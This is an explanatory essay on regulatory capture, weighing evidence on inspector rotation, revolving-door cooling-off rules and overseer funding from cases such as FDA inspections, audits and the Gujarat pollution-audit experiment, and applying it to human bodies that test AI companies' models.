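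A strong job market increased both the number of patent examiners who left for private firms and the favours they did for their future employers. Private firms hired about three times as many examiners in good years such as 2005 as in bad ones such as 2009. The extra leniency toward future employers averaged 16 percentage points in years of strong private-sector job growth and 7.4 in weak ones. Multiplying the two ratios suggests that these favours were roughly six times as common in a good year as in a bad one. This estimate is crude because the two comparisons do not use exactly the same years.

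The incentive to go easy on a future employer can change as fast as the job market, so an overseer need not lose its independence gradually. A testing body could become more lenient within a year of a surge in industry hiring, and stricter again in a slump. AI overseers have never been through a long slump in demand for their staff, so their record so far may reflect an unusually strong incentive to be lenient.

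High turnover could also prolong the bias that recruits bring from industry. If an oversight body of constant size loses 4% of its staff a year, about a fifth of them will have worked there for less than five years. At 14%, the share is about half. If most of the replacements come from the companies it tests, many of them will leave before the sympathy that Kubic and colleagues measured fades.

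## Do inspectors soften as they get to know a firm, and does rotation prevent it?

An inspector who never wants a job at the firm she checks may still treat it differently after a few years of visits. She learns where the trouble usually is, which records to ask for and which managers give straight answers, so she should find more faults. But faults that struck her on the first visit also start to look normal, and it becomes harder to write up people she knows and likes.

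Rotation, which moves inspectors to a different firm after a set time, undoes both effects, so it helps only if the softening outweighs the learning. Suppose an inspector notices a share k of a site's faults and reports a share w of the faults she notices. The share that ends up in her report is kw. The numbers below are invented:

| Visit by the same inspector | Notices (k) | Reports (w) | Share of faults reported (kw) |
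|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 90% | 54% |
| Second | 70% | 80% | 56% |
| Third | 75% | 65% | 49% |

Replacing this inspector after one visit would do slight harm, and replacing her after two would help.

If two newcomers inspect the site independently, each misses or leaves out 46% of the faults, but both fail to report only 21% (0.46 × 0.46), so together they report 79%. The gain disappears if one defers to the other. The same two people could also have inspected two sites instead, reporting 54% of the faults at each.

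Researchers can rarely observe k and w separately. The number of faults reported also depends on the site's condition, so the best studies look at later failures, compare inspections of the same site, or use chance differences in scheduling.

### When the same inspector comes back

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects factories that make medical devices, normally about every two years. *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) tested whether the results predicted later product recalls, using 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls from 2000 to 2006. On average, they did. In one model, plants that passed with no action required had a recall rate about a third lower than plants where the FDA found problems serious enough for official action.

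That predictive value faded as the same investigator kept returning. The risk of a recall was also 21% higher after an investigator's second visit to a plant than after the first, and 57% higher after the third than after the first, whatever the investigator had concluded.

The 57% is much less certain than the 21%, because the data include 1,285 second visits but only 171 third visits. The FDA did not assign investigators at random, and they returned more often to plants making devices that need the strictest form of approval. But Ball and colleagues found that repeat visits were not linked to a plant's recent recalls or its previous inspection result, which makes it less likely that the FDA was sending familiar investigators to deteriorating plants. The pattern also held when they compared visits by the same investigator, so a few lax investigators don't explain it.

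It is less clear that the investigators became lenient. They called for official action about as often on repeat visits as on first ones, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an 18% fall in the odds. They may instead have failed to notice that a plant was getting worse. Siemsen suggested in INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017) that the plants may have relaxed their standards because they knew who was coming. Managers who trust an investigator may also be quicker to announce a recall, in which case some of the extra recalls would be good news, but that wouldn't easily explain why clean inspections stopped predicting fewer recalls.

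The most useful result is that an investigator's repeat visits raised the risk of a recall only when nobody else had inspected the plant in between. These back-to-back visits made up 73% of repeat visits, and each raised the risk by about a fifth. When somebody else had inspected the plant in between, the risk in the same model was about 40% lower for each such return. Only 423 inspections were of this kind, so the size of the drop is doubtful, but a drop is what one would expect if a break restores an inspector's alertness while she keeps much of what she learned.

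According to INFORMS, which publishes the journal, the researchers estimated that rotation would prevent about 100 recalls a year, or 20%, for $800,000 in extra travel, which is $8,000 per recall. The 20% looks high because only a third of the inspections were repeat visits. If recalls had been spread evenly across all inspections, removing the extra risk would have prevented about 8% of them. Rotation could prevent 20% only if recalls were concentrated at the plants that investigators revisited. Even at 8%, rotation would probably be worth the travel costs.

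Familiarity has a much smaller effect on the private auditors that clothing and electronics brands hire to check working conditions at their suppliers. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied 16,795 audits by one large auditing company, covering 5,819 factories in 66 countries. It compared audits of the same factory over time and found that teams reported 4% fewer violations, or about 6.2 instead of 6.5, when they included someone who had audited that factory before.

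A simple comparison of new and returning auditors would have exaggerated this difference, because factories had fewer violations at each successive audit, whoever did it. Compared with the first audit, they had 0.9 fewer at the second, 2.2 fewer at the third and 2.8 fewer at the fourth. Most of this decline probably came from factories fixing what auditors found. Short and colleagues estimated the effect of a familiar auditor after allowing for the decline. The auditing company told them that it assigned people mainly by language and availability, so it probably wasn't sending returning auditors to the better factories.

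Knowing a firm can make an auditor miss things, because people tend to look where they found problems last time. Short and colleagues offer this as one reason for the drop, alongside cosy relationships with managers, but their data cannot separate the two. The difference matters because a checklist or a different set of tests might help an auditor whose attention has narrowed, but would do little for one who is reluctant to offend.

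General auditing experience had the opposite effect from experience of one factory. Teams reported more violations the longer their longest-serving member had worked at the auditing company, though the gain levelled off at roughly nine years. They also reported about 0.14 more violations for each additional training course their best-trained member had taken. An auditor who rotates to another factory keeps these skills and loses only the benefit of knowing the old site, which is a smaller loss than defenders of long postings sometimes imply.

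### Adding an inspector offshore

Studies of oil and gas platforms in the Gulf of Mexico have tested the effects of both familiarity and team size. Inspectors flew out by helicopter and could issue a warning, shut down a piece of equipment, or stop all production, which could cost a large platform more than $900,000 a day. Government investigators learned that workers tried to deter inspectors with remarks such as "there goes my bonus".

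In October 2003 the government closed its inspection office in Corpus Christi, Texas, and merged the area with a neighbouring district, which brought in inspectors who knew the platforms less well. The average number of times that inspectors in the two areas had visited the platform they were checking in the previous five years fell from 1.4 to 0.5. *The Effect of Inspector Group Size and Familiarity on Enforcement and Deterrence* (Muehlenbachs, Staubli and Cohen, 2013) compared the merged district with the rest of the Gulf. Equipment shutdowns rose by 0.23 per inspection, against an average of 0.37, while warnings and full shutdowns did not change significantly.

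This evidence for rotation is weaker than it looks. Familiarity fell immediately after the merger, but the year-by-year results show no statistically significant rise in equipment shutdowns until 2009. A merger also brings new managers and office habits, which could themselves have made inspections stricter. On safety, the introduction reports no significant change in accidents, while the results section reports a significant fall. Muehlenbachs and colleagues left the familiarity test out of their 2015 revision, so the test deserves little weight.

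That revision, *The Impact of Team Inspections on Enforcement and Deterrence*, focuses on team size and uses the weather as a natural experiment. The merged district was so large that high winds often closed one part of it and left the rest open. Inspectors who could not reach their own platforms joined colleagues flying elsewhere, so some platforms got a larger team for reasons unrelated to their condition.

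Across 2,008 inspections, an additional inspector led to 0.25 more full shutdowns per inspection, compared with an average of 0.03. Warnings and equipment shutdowns did not rise significantly. Another inspector should help find faults of every kind, so a rise in only the most severe penalty might mean that having colleagues present made inspectors more willing to impose it. But the estimates for the milder penalties are too imprecise to rule out a change.

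The main estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.48. Muehlenbachs and colleagues compare the estimate with the average of 0.02 full shutdowns ordered by an inspector working alone, and argue that sending an inspector to join a colleague achieves about twelve times as much as sending her to another platform. At the bottom of the confidence interval, though, she would achieve about the same either way.

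It may also take a third inspector to make penalties harsher. In a simpler comparison that did not use the weather, teams of two did not impose significantly harsher penalties than lone inspectors, while teams of three ordered 0.12 more full shutdowns and 0.66 more equipment shutdowns per inspection. Only 89 inspections had three people, and managers may have sent large teams to platforms they already distrusted. Even so, the comparison weakens the case that adding a second inspector is enough.

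Stricter penalties don't necessarily prevent accidents. Platforms reported fewer spills and injuries after inspections by larger teams, but such events are rare, so the difference could easily have been due to chance. Platforms also reported their own accidents, so closer inspection might have made them more honest as well as safer.

### Why compulsory rotation did little for audits

Financial auditing has used compulsory rotation the longest. The partner who leads a US public company's audit must step down after five years and stay away for another five. Until Congress tightened the rule after the Enron scandal, partners could serve for seven years and had to stay away for two.

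Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2017), in *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*, used confidential data from the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, to test whether audits got worse over a partner's five-year term. The data covered 3,333 companies, six large audit firms and 3,852 changes of partner between 2008 and 2014. By most measures, including PCAOB inspection findings, quality did not decline. The study was large enough to detect a yearly change as small as 0.07% of a company's total assets in accruals, the accounting estimates that managers can use to flatter profits.

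Companies announced more corrections to past accounts in the first two years after a change of partner, the one sign that new partners saw things their predecessors had missed. But the published version, *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, finds little overall support for the benefits of a "fresh look".

The harm from lost knowledge was easier to see. Audit hours rose after a rotation, because the new partner had to learn the business, and then fell over the next five years. Fees fell after a rotation and then rose, so the audit firm did more work for less money in the first year. Audit firms eased the transition by having the incoming partner "shadow" the outgoing one, especially at large, complicated clients. When a company changed audit firms rather than just partners, the disruption was greater, and the PCAOB was more likely to find fault with the new firm's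 first audit.

Rotation may still help. Every partner in the study had to leave within five years, so it cannot show what would have happened if they had stayed for eight or fifteen. Gipper and colleagues suggest that five years may be short enough to prevent a serious decline in audit quality. The threat of lawsuits and PCAOB inspections may also keep American partners careful, however well they know a client. Studies of other countries and smaller samples have variously found that rotation improves audits, worsens them or makes no difference.

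An audit partner also differs from an FDA investigator in having a team and a review partner who checks the work. These colleagues may already do much of what rotation is supposed to do. Audits showed clearer signs of a fresh look when the lead partner and the review partner left together, with more corrections to past accounts in the new team's first year. This suggests that two people who have worked on the same client for years can start to miss the same problems.

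### Rotation at nuclear plants, airlines and banks

The NRC stations resident inspectors at American nuclear plants, usually at least two to a site, and limits each one to seven years at a plant. The limit used to be five years. The NRC extended it partly because forced moves uprooted families and made experienced inspectors harder to keep, and partly because it lost knowledge of a plant whenever an inspector left. These are reasonable arguments, but they are not evidence that inspectors stay alert in years six and seven. If nuclear inspectors soften as quickly as the FDA's seem to, even five years is too long to prevent it.

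The boric acid that inspectors misjudged at Davis-Besse shows why the choice is difficult. A newcomer might have been more alarmed by it, but a better-trained inspector might have known that it was corroding the steel, no matter how long she had worked there.

After the Southwest Airlines scandal, the inspector general wanted the FAA to rotate supervisors rather than ordinary inspectors. The House of Representatives passed a bill in July 2008 that would have limited a supervising inspector to five years with one airline, but it did not become law. Rotating supervisors made sense in that case, because the two whistleblowers who worked under the principal inspector had spoken up despite their familiarity with the airline. Moving only him would have preserved most of the office's knowledge.

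Bank examiners have closer contact with the firms they inspect than almost any other inspectors, because those at the largest American banks have traditionally worked full-time inside the bank. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine why its supervisors had failed to act before the financial crisis. Beim interviewed staff and described a culture in which they deferred to the banks and were afraid to contradict their own superiors. Supervisors depended on the banks for information, and being agreeable made it easier to get. One employee told Beim they had seen capture set in within three weeks on the job.

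Three weeks is one person's impression, but if it is even roughly right, no practical rotation schedule could prevent the problem. Three weeks is too short for a new examiner to form close ties with a bank, but long enough to learn from her colleagues which questions are unwelcome. That would be Kwak's cultural capture passing from colleague to colleague, and replacing one examiner at a time would not remove it.

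Carmen Segarra's experience fits this explanation. She joined the New York Fed in 2011, worked on its team at Goldman Sachs and lost her job after seven months. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations, and ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* released extracts in 2014. Segarra had concluded that Goldman lacked an adequate policy on conflicts of interest, and said her superiors pressed her to change that finding. In one recording, the Fed's senior supervisor at Goldman called one of the bank's deals "legal but shady", but his team raised it with the bank only gently. The New York Fed denied her allegations and said it had fired her for poor performance. A court dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds without deciding who was right.

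One dismissed employee's recordings can't show how the New York Fed usually behaved. But if Segarra's account is accurate, she gave the Fed the fresh view that rotation is meant to supply, and it made no difference because her superiors could overrule her findings.

Good evidence on rotating individual bank examiners is scarce, even though the agency that supervises national banks generally moves the lead examiner at a large bank after about five years. The evidence on alternating between agencies is much better. At many American banks, state and federal examiners take turns on a fixed timetable. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi found that federal examiners lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did. Banks also failed more often where state examiners were more lenient relative to federal ones, which suggests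 that the federal examiners were not just being fussy. The study shows that regular alternation can reveal a lenient overseer that would otherwise go unnoticed, but because it compares two agencies, it does not show that either grew softer with familiarity.

### Which arrangement has the best support?

The best-supported rule is that the same person should not lead two inspections of a firm in a row. The FDA study and the factory audits both support it, though the effect in the audits is small. It loses less expertise than permanently reassigning the inspector, who can come back later. None of this evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers assigned inspectors by lottery, as they have with pollution auditors in India. But the rule has few enough drawbacks that fairly weak evidence justifies it.

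The evidence for larger teams comes from a better research design, but the result is less certain. Larger teams make most sense where a missed fault could be disastrous and the overseer has few firms to inspect, so it loses little by concentrating its staff. Both conditions hold for AI testing bodies. The extra tester should be able to record a disagreement without the team leader's approval, or she may add nothing. Someone from another institute would be a better choice than a colleague who has worked on the same company's models for as long as the rest of the team has.

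The case for a fixed limit of five or seven years is weaker. The audit study found no decline within five years, while the FDA study suggests a problem after about two. Softening may depend on the number of visits rather than the number of years. AI evaluators can test several models from one company in a single year, so a limit set in years could allow them far more contact with the company than an FDA investigator has with a firm in a decade.

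Rotation is harder for AI oversight bodies because experts are scarce. An institute with two specialists in biological weapons would often have to send them back to the same companies, even if it rotated them among five. It could still change who leads each test and who signs the report, and have the previous leader brief the next one, as audit firms do. This would help if individual testers have grown too comfortable with a company, but not much if the whole institute depends on the company's goodwill for access, because the next leader would depend on it too.

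## Do cooling-off rules keep regulators independent?

Rotation doesn't address the job a firm may offer an inspector afterwards. Governments usually handle that with cooling-off rules. The United States has tried to restrict moves between government and business since at least the late 1800s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Service and the “Revolving Door” in Cabinet Departments*.

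Some rules ban a former official from taking a job with a firm she oversaw. Others let her take the job but forbid her to represent the firm before her old agency. A few apply to people who join government from industry and bar them from working on their former employer's cases.

### What the rules forbid

A 2004 law (12 U.S.C. 1820(k)) bars senior US bank examiners from accepting pay from a bank they examined, or from its holding company, for one year after leaving their agency, according to the Federal Register's *One Year Post-Employment Restrictions for Senior Examiners* (2005). The ban covers consulting and board seats as well as ordinary jobs. Examiners who break it can be barred from banking for up to five years and fined up to $250,000, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the statute.

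At the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the ban covers only examiners who had continuing, lead responsibility for a bank for at least two of their last twelve months at the agency, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. An examiner who hands over a bank eleven months before she resigns can join that bank the day after she leaves. She can also go straight to a competing bank that she never examined.

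After the Southwest scandal, the FAA adopted a rule that bars an airline from using a former inspector to represent it before the agency if she inspected that airline, or supervised those who did, in the previous two years. The airline can still hire her for other work.

Senior federal officials face a similar one-year ban on contacting their old agency. Kalmenovitz and colleagues describe how the ban applies to a lawyer who leaves the SEC for a firm that defends clients against it. She may not argue a case against the SEC, write to its staff or sit in a meeting with them, but she may advise colleagues who do.

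Rules for people arriving from industry are less common. In January 2009, President Obama ordered political appointees to stay out of matters involving a former employer or client for two years.

Japan bars most of its nuclear regulator's officials from returning to pro-nuclear ministries, and the ban has no set length. An official who expects to go back to such a ministry has good reason not to offend it, so the rule protects mainly against political control. It doesn't stop officials from joining a utility.

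### Do fewer people change sides?

Bans reduce job moves, at least while they last. *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection* (Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues, 2026) compares legislators in US states that adopted a ban with those in states that had not yet done so or never did. Before the bans, 6.1% of departing legislators registered as lobbyists within a year and 9.4% within two years. The bans cut these figures by 3.9 and 5.4 percentage points.

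Employers can respond to a cooling-off rule by hiring someone it doesn't cover. In 2007 Congress imposed a one-year lobbying ban on some of its former staff. According to a 2014 study that Kalmenovitz and colleagues cite, fewer of them became lobbyists, but demand for staff outside the ban rose by an equivalent amount.

Officials can also avoid the federal contact ban by keeping their basic salary below a threshold, which was $172,400 in 2021. Kalmenovitz and colleagues found salaries clustered just below it at 33 of the 166 agencies they tested. At those agencies, about half of the staff who would otherwise have earned slightly more than the threshold stayed under it. On average, they would give up at most about $6,400 a year to do so.

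Employees stayed below the salary threshold by accepting fewer promotions and smaller raises as they approached it. Poor performance doesn't explain this, since over their careers they earned more promotions and larger bonuses than comparable colleagues. The SEC provides a useful check because its staff were exempt until 2014. Their salaries did not cluster below the threshold before then, but clearly did afterwards. Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street* found the same response among congressional staff, whose 2007 ban also depends on salary.

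A salary threshold is therefore a poor way to decide whom a ban covers, because the people who most want a private career are the most likely to avoid it. Staff just below the threshold were more likely to leave government, and those who left were more than twice as likely to become lobbyists, although very few did. A rule based on duties, like the one for bank examiners, is harder to avoid by turning down a raise.

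Many former officials wait longer than the rules require. Asaf Eckstein, Ziv Granov and Ariel Shillo, writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog in 2025, examined 6,430 directors and senior executives at the companies in the S&P 500 index. Of the 495 who had worked in government, just over a third had joined their company within two years of leaving government. People from Congress and the Federal Reserve moved sooner than people from the SEC or the Department of Justice. Only 128 had moved to a company in the sector where they had worked as officials, so even a strict two-year ban on joining regulated firms would have affected a small part of this group. But the study did not test whether any rule made people wait, and it omits lower-ranking jobs, which are the ones most inspectors would take.

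### Do decisions change?

A ban could reduce job moves without improving regulation. Law and Long (2012), in *What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?*, tested whether such laws affect electricity prices, which state utility commissioners help set. A commissioner who hopes to work for a power company might let it charge more, so a law that limits such jobs should lower prices.

One study, using data from 1960 to 1996, found that industrial customers paid 5% to 9% less in each of the first four years after a state passed a cooling-off law. From the fifth year, the law had no significant effect on industrial prices, and household and commercial prices never changed significantly. The temporary fall may be smaller than it looks, because by the same measure industrial prices in these states were already about 4% lower in the year before the law, although that difference could be due to chance.

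Law and Long suggest that commissions eventually had to let companies recover rising costs, or that the companies found other ways, such as campaign donations, to influence commissioners. They also point out that large industrial customers may have remained free to hire former commissioners. If so, the laws may have partly replaced one industry's influence with another's.

The evidence from municipal bonds is more encouraging. When an American town borrows money, its officials often negotiate the terms with an underwriter, usually an investment bank, which buys the bonds and resells them. Unusual terms, such as floating interest rates, make a bond harder for other dealers to trade and so increase the underwriter's profits. In *Search Frictions and Product Design in the Municipal Bond Market*, Brancaccio and Kang (2025) studied 13,118 bond issues from 2010 to 2013. Bonds were about 6% less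 complex after states extended their cooling-off rules to local officials. Rules for state officials, who don't negotiate these deals, had little or no effect.

That is the pattern one would expect if the prospect of a job had been influencing the negotiations. The effect was also larger where no local newspapers watched the officials, and it grew after the rules had been in place for three years, whereas the effect on electricity prices disappeared. But only two states, New Mexico and Virginia, extended their rules to local officials during the period, so other events in those states could explain the result. Simpler bonds also aren't always better for the public. Brancaccio and Kang found that unusual terms reduced the risk of default by making repayment more flexible.

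The SEC's loss of its exemption in 2014 offers a third test. Kalmenovitz and colleagues compared about 600 enforcement lawyers with salaries within $5,000 of the threshold. After the change, lawyers just above it became about 35 percentage points more likely to bring a case in a given year, relative to lawyers just below it. Kalmenovitz and colleagues conclude that the ban made private jobs less valuable to the lawyers it covered, giving them less reason to be lenient.

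However, in the study's simplest comparison, the lawyers above the threshold were about as active as before, while those below it became 40 percentage points less likely to bring a case. The lawyers could also partly choose which side of the threshold they were on. The share below it rose from 64% before the change to 94% after, so the few who remained above may have been people who never wanted to leave. The study provides convincing evidence that lawyers adjusted their pay to avoid the ban, but less convincing evidence that the ban made anyone stricter.

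### When does a ban change the decision to leave?

A one-year ban may have little effect when the pay gap is large. Suppose an AI tester earns $150,000 a year at a public institute, and a company whose models she tests would pay her $600,000. She expects to work for another ten years. If she stays, she will earn $1.5 million. If she leaves and the ban forces her to spend a year without pay, she will earn $5.4 million over the remaining nine years. The ban delays her move but gives her no financial reason to stay.

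More generally, let g be her government salary, p the private salary, N the years she has left to work and L the length of an unpaid ban. Ignoring raises and interest, she gains by leaving whenever

L < N(1 − g/p)

With ten years left, the shortest ban that would keep her depends on the pay gap:

| Private salary | Shortest ban that removes the gain from leaving |
|---|---|
| 10% higher | 11 months |
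| 20% higher | 20 months |
| Twice as high | 5 years |
| Four times as high | 7.5 years |

A one-year ban can therefore change the decision of an official whose private offer is only slightly better than her salary, who is close to retirement, whose prospective employer won't hold the offer, or who can't afford a year without pay. But if she can match her government salary elsewhere during the ban, for example at a university, the ban costs her nothing compared with staying.

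The ban also barely weakens her incentive to please the company while she is still at the institute. It reduces her gain from leaving by 13%, from $4.5 million to $3.9 million. Kalmenovitz and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a model fitted to federal pay data. In their simulations, doubling the ban to two years reduced leniency by only 0.5%, and abolishing it increased leniency by 1.7%.

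They found that doubling the expected cost of being caught would halve leniency, and suggest that closer internal supervision may be more useful than longer bans. The estimate needs caution because it follows almost directly from the formula they chose for the cost of leniency. But supervision has the advantage that nobody can avoid it by turning down a raise.

A short ban is more useful for protecting information. If Brian Sweet had had to wait a year before joining KPMG, his list of planned PCAOB inspections would have been useless, although a colleague still at the PCAOB could have given him a new one. An AI evaluator's knowledge of unpublished tests would also be less useful after a year if her institute had replaced the tests by then.

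### The cost in recruits

The tester in the example would probably leave despite the ban, but it might have discouraged her from joining the institute. Suppose she is choosing between spending ten years at the company and spending the first three of them at the institute. Without a ban, the three years at the institute cost her $1.35 million in lost pay. With an unpaid one-year ban, they cost $1.95 million, or 44% more. If the institute paid her salary during the ban, the cost would be $1.8 million.

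Evidence on real recruits is thin, but most of it points the same way. Law and Long traced 97 utility commissioners who left office between 1994 and 2005. Commissioners whose states barred them from later working on their old cases had served about three years less than the others, when the average was 6.6 years. They were also about 40 percentage points less likely to take a private job. Law and Long's companion paper, *Revolving door laws and state public utility commissioners* (2011), found that commissioners in states with such laws had less expertise. The samples are small, and states with and without the laws may differ in other ways.

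Fisman and colleagues found that bans reduced the number of new candidates for state legislatures by about 15%. The bans were more likely to deter moderates than people with strong ideological reasons to run. Their effect on candidates' education was unclear, though Fisman and colleagues cite an Italian study in which similar restrictions produced better-educated politicians. Bans also made sitting legislators more likely to seek another term, whereas utility commissioners served shorter terms under them, so evidence from elected politicians may not apply to regulators.

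Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimate a much smaller effect. In their model, a two-year ban would reduce the supply of federal staff by only 0.13%, partly because staff can avoid the ban by staying below the salary threshold. An AI institute would probably lose more staff if its ban had no such loophole and it competed with employers paying several times its salaries. Lucca and colleagues warned, in a passage quoted on John Cochrane's blog, that tighter rules could make it harder for bank regulators to keep talented staff unless other incentives changed too.

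Law and Long mention that several lawyers left New York's state government after it restricted the jobs employees could take after leaving, in 1987. An institute that imposes a ban on existing staff could lose some of them at once. If it applied the ban only to new recruits, it would have to wait years for the full benefit.

### Should the rules focus on people arriving?

In *Revolving Doors*, Jabotinsky (2021) argues that governments worry too much about officials who leave for industry and too little about people who arrive from it. On this account, former regulators still identify with their old colleagues for at least the first few months, so they may make their new employers more willing to follow the rules. Recruits from industry likewise bring their old loyalties into government. Jabotinsky acknowledges that the theory needs testing.

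Some evidence suggests that regulators' past jobs threaten their independence more than their future ones. Shive and Forster found that financial firms became less risky after hiring former regulators, while SEC reviewers missed more errors when they had once worked for the company's auditor. But patent examiners favoured their future employers, which is strong evidence against dropping cooling-off rules altogether.

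The usual entry rules would not have prevented the problem at the SEC. Cooling-off periods typically last one or two years, and the reviewers' bias lasted longer, as Toynbee and her co-authors point out in an article for the McCombs School of Business. The rules also mostly cover direct ties, so a ban on handling a former employer's cases would not have applied to reviews of that employer's clients.

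An entry rule is less likely than an exit ban to deter recruits, because it doesn't limit what they can earn later. But it prevents the overseer from assigning a new expert to the company she knows best. A large agency can give the case to someone else, but an AI institute whose only two specialists in biological weapons were hired from the same company would have to waive the rule or test that company's models without them.

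## Does it matter who pays the overseer?

Rotation and cooling-off rules deal with the interests of individual staff. The organisation that employs them also needs an income, and whoever provides the money may be able to withhold it after an unwelcome finding. How easily they can do so depends on the arrangement:

- **Public budget.** A legislature votes the money, usually every year. The firms cannot cut it, but politicians can. AISI and its American counterpart both work this way.
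- **Compulsory levy.** The law makes every firm in an industry contribute. A firm that dislikes a finding still has to pay, though it can lobby for a lower levy.
- **Fees that follow the firm's choice.** A firm picks one of several official overseers and pays the one it picks. An overseer that is stricter than the others may lose the fees.
- **Direct payment.** The firm hires whoever checks it, as AI companies do when they pay for an outside audit, and can hire someone else next time.

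If a firm can take its money elsewhere, an honest finding may cost the overseer a customer. Let q be the increase in the chance of losing the customer, V the value of that customer's future business, c the chance that someone catches a false report, and P the penalty for it. Honesty pays when

cP > qV

Suppose a customer is worth 100 to the overseer, and an unfavorable report raises the chance of losing that customer by 40 percentage points. Honesty then costs the overseer 40 on average. If someone catches only one false report in twenty, the penalty has to exceed 800 to make honesty worthwhile. If a levy or a public budget funds the overseer instead, an unfavorable report has almost no effect on its income, so a small penalty is enough. But a secure income doesn't prevent bribes, and it gives nobody a reason to do the checks properly.

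### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit an environmental audit every year. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons and measures air and water pollutants. The rules were quite strict on paper. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports.

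The regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the audit results were unreliable. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory, cost about 40,000 rupees, but the average price of an audit was around 24,000, and a factory could buy a report for as little as 10,000 (about $200). At those prices, some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 plants that qualified for these audits in two industrial regions. They chose 233 at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

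1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditor's readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

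Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old system, where auditors did not expect it. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, but 59% of the repeat readings were above it. About 73% of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

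Under the new system, that share fell to about 5%, a reduction of roughly 80%. The drop was not simply a result of more honest auditors volunteering for the new system. Of the 34 audit firms active in 2010, 15 worked under both systems, and these firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when the plant was not paying them. Most of the bias in Gujarat disappeared when the incentives changed, although some researchers had argued that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved with a client.

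Plants in the new system also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, which was 0.30 standard deviations lower, while the difference in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. The overall estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves it, to 0.11.

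The dirtiest plants made almost all the cuts in pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. Closure warnings and orders to cut off utilities made up more than 70% of its actions against plants polluting at over ten times the limit, but less than 10% of its actions against those at under 1.5 times the limit. Accurate reports improved behaviour only where someone was likely to act on them. This is a concern for AI testing bodies that cannot penalise companies.

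Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a package, so we can't tell from the experiment how much central payment achieved by itself. They expect the parts to depend on one another. If a central pool paid auditors but plants could still choose them, a plant would look for a lenient one. If plants could not choose but nobody repeated the readings, an auditor could take a bribe or invent the figures. In the inequality above, random assignment lowers q, repeat readings raise c, and pay for accuracy raises P. There is some separate evidence for accuracy pay. The pollution levels that auditors reported rose by 0.26 standard deviations when it began, but this is a comparison over time and not part of the randomized comparison.

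Two years is also too short to show whether the improvement would last. Duflo and colleagues warn that the staff who repeated the readings might eventually have colluded with the auditors. They estimate the reform's cost at about $1,300 per plant and, very tentatively, its benefits at $7,300.

The problem of direct payment is not limited to Indian factories. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit-rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake. Concern for reputation can counter this pressure, and even in Gujarat there was some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more, but this was clearly not enough to keep auditors honest under the old system.

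Paying overseers for accuracy requires a way to check their findings. With pollution, a second team can measure the true level ten days later. A second team could also rerun a test on an AI model, but if the test was weak, both teams would get the same wrong result. The Cato Institute's *Paying Bank Examiners for Performance* proposes bonuses tied to the value of a bank's debt and shares, and to the timing of the decision to take over a failing bank. Market prices are hard for an examiner to fake, but she might be able to keep them high until her bonus arrived by staying quiet about a problem.

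### The Office of Thrift Supervision

American banks have long had some choice of regulator, because the type of charter a bank holds determines who supervises it. In 1989, after the savings and loan crisis, Congress created the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) to oversee thrifts, which are banks that specialise in home loans. Its funding came from fees paid by the thrifts it supervised, so it lost income when a thrift switched to another kind of charter and gained income when a bank became a thrift.

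Countrywide Financial, a very large mortgage lender, became a thrift in 2007. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) summarises the official inquiry's explanation. One of Countrywide's regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), had begun to examine its property appraisals more closely. The other, the Federal Reserve, had criticised a type of mortgage that let borrowers choose how much to pay each month. By changing its charter, Countrywide moved from both regulators to the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS).

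This is good evidence that Countrywide chose its regulator to escape scrutiny, but weaker evidence that the OTS lowered its standards to attract Countrywide's fees, which it might have gained anyway.

The OTS already supervised Washington Mutual, a thrift with about $300 billion in assets. Fees rose with a thrift's size, so the agency would have lost a large part of its budget if Washington Mutual had left. The thrift collapsed in September 2008, the largest bank failure in American history. Congressional investigators concluded that the failure was largely due to delayed corrective action, and they attributed the delay to inconsistent oversight by the OTS and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits. If JPMorgan Chase had not agreed to take over Washington Mutual's assets, the failure would have used up the deposit insurance fund.

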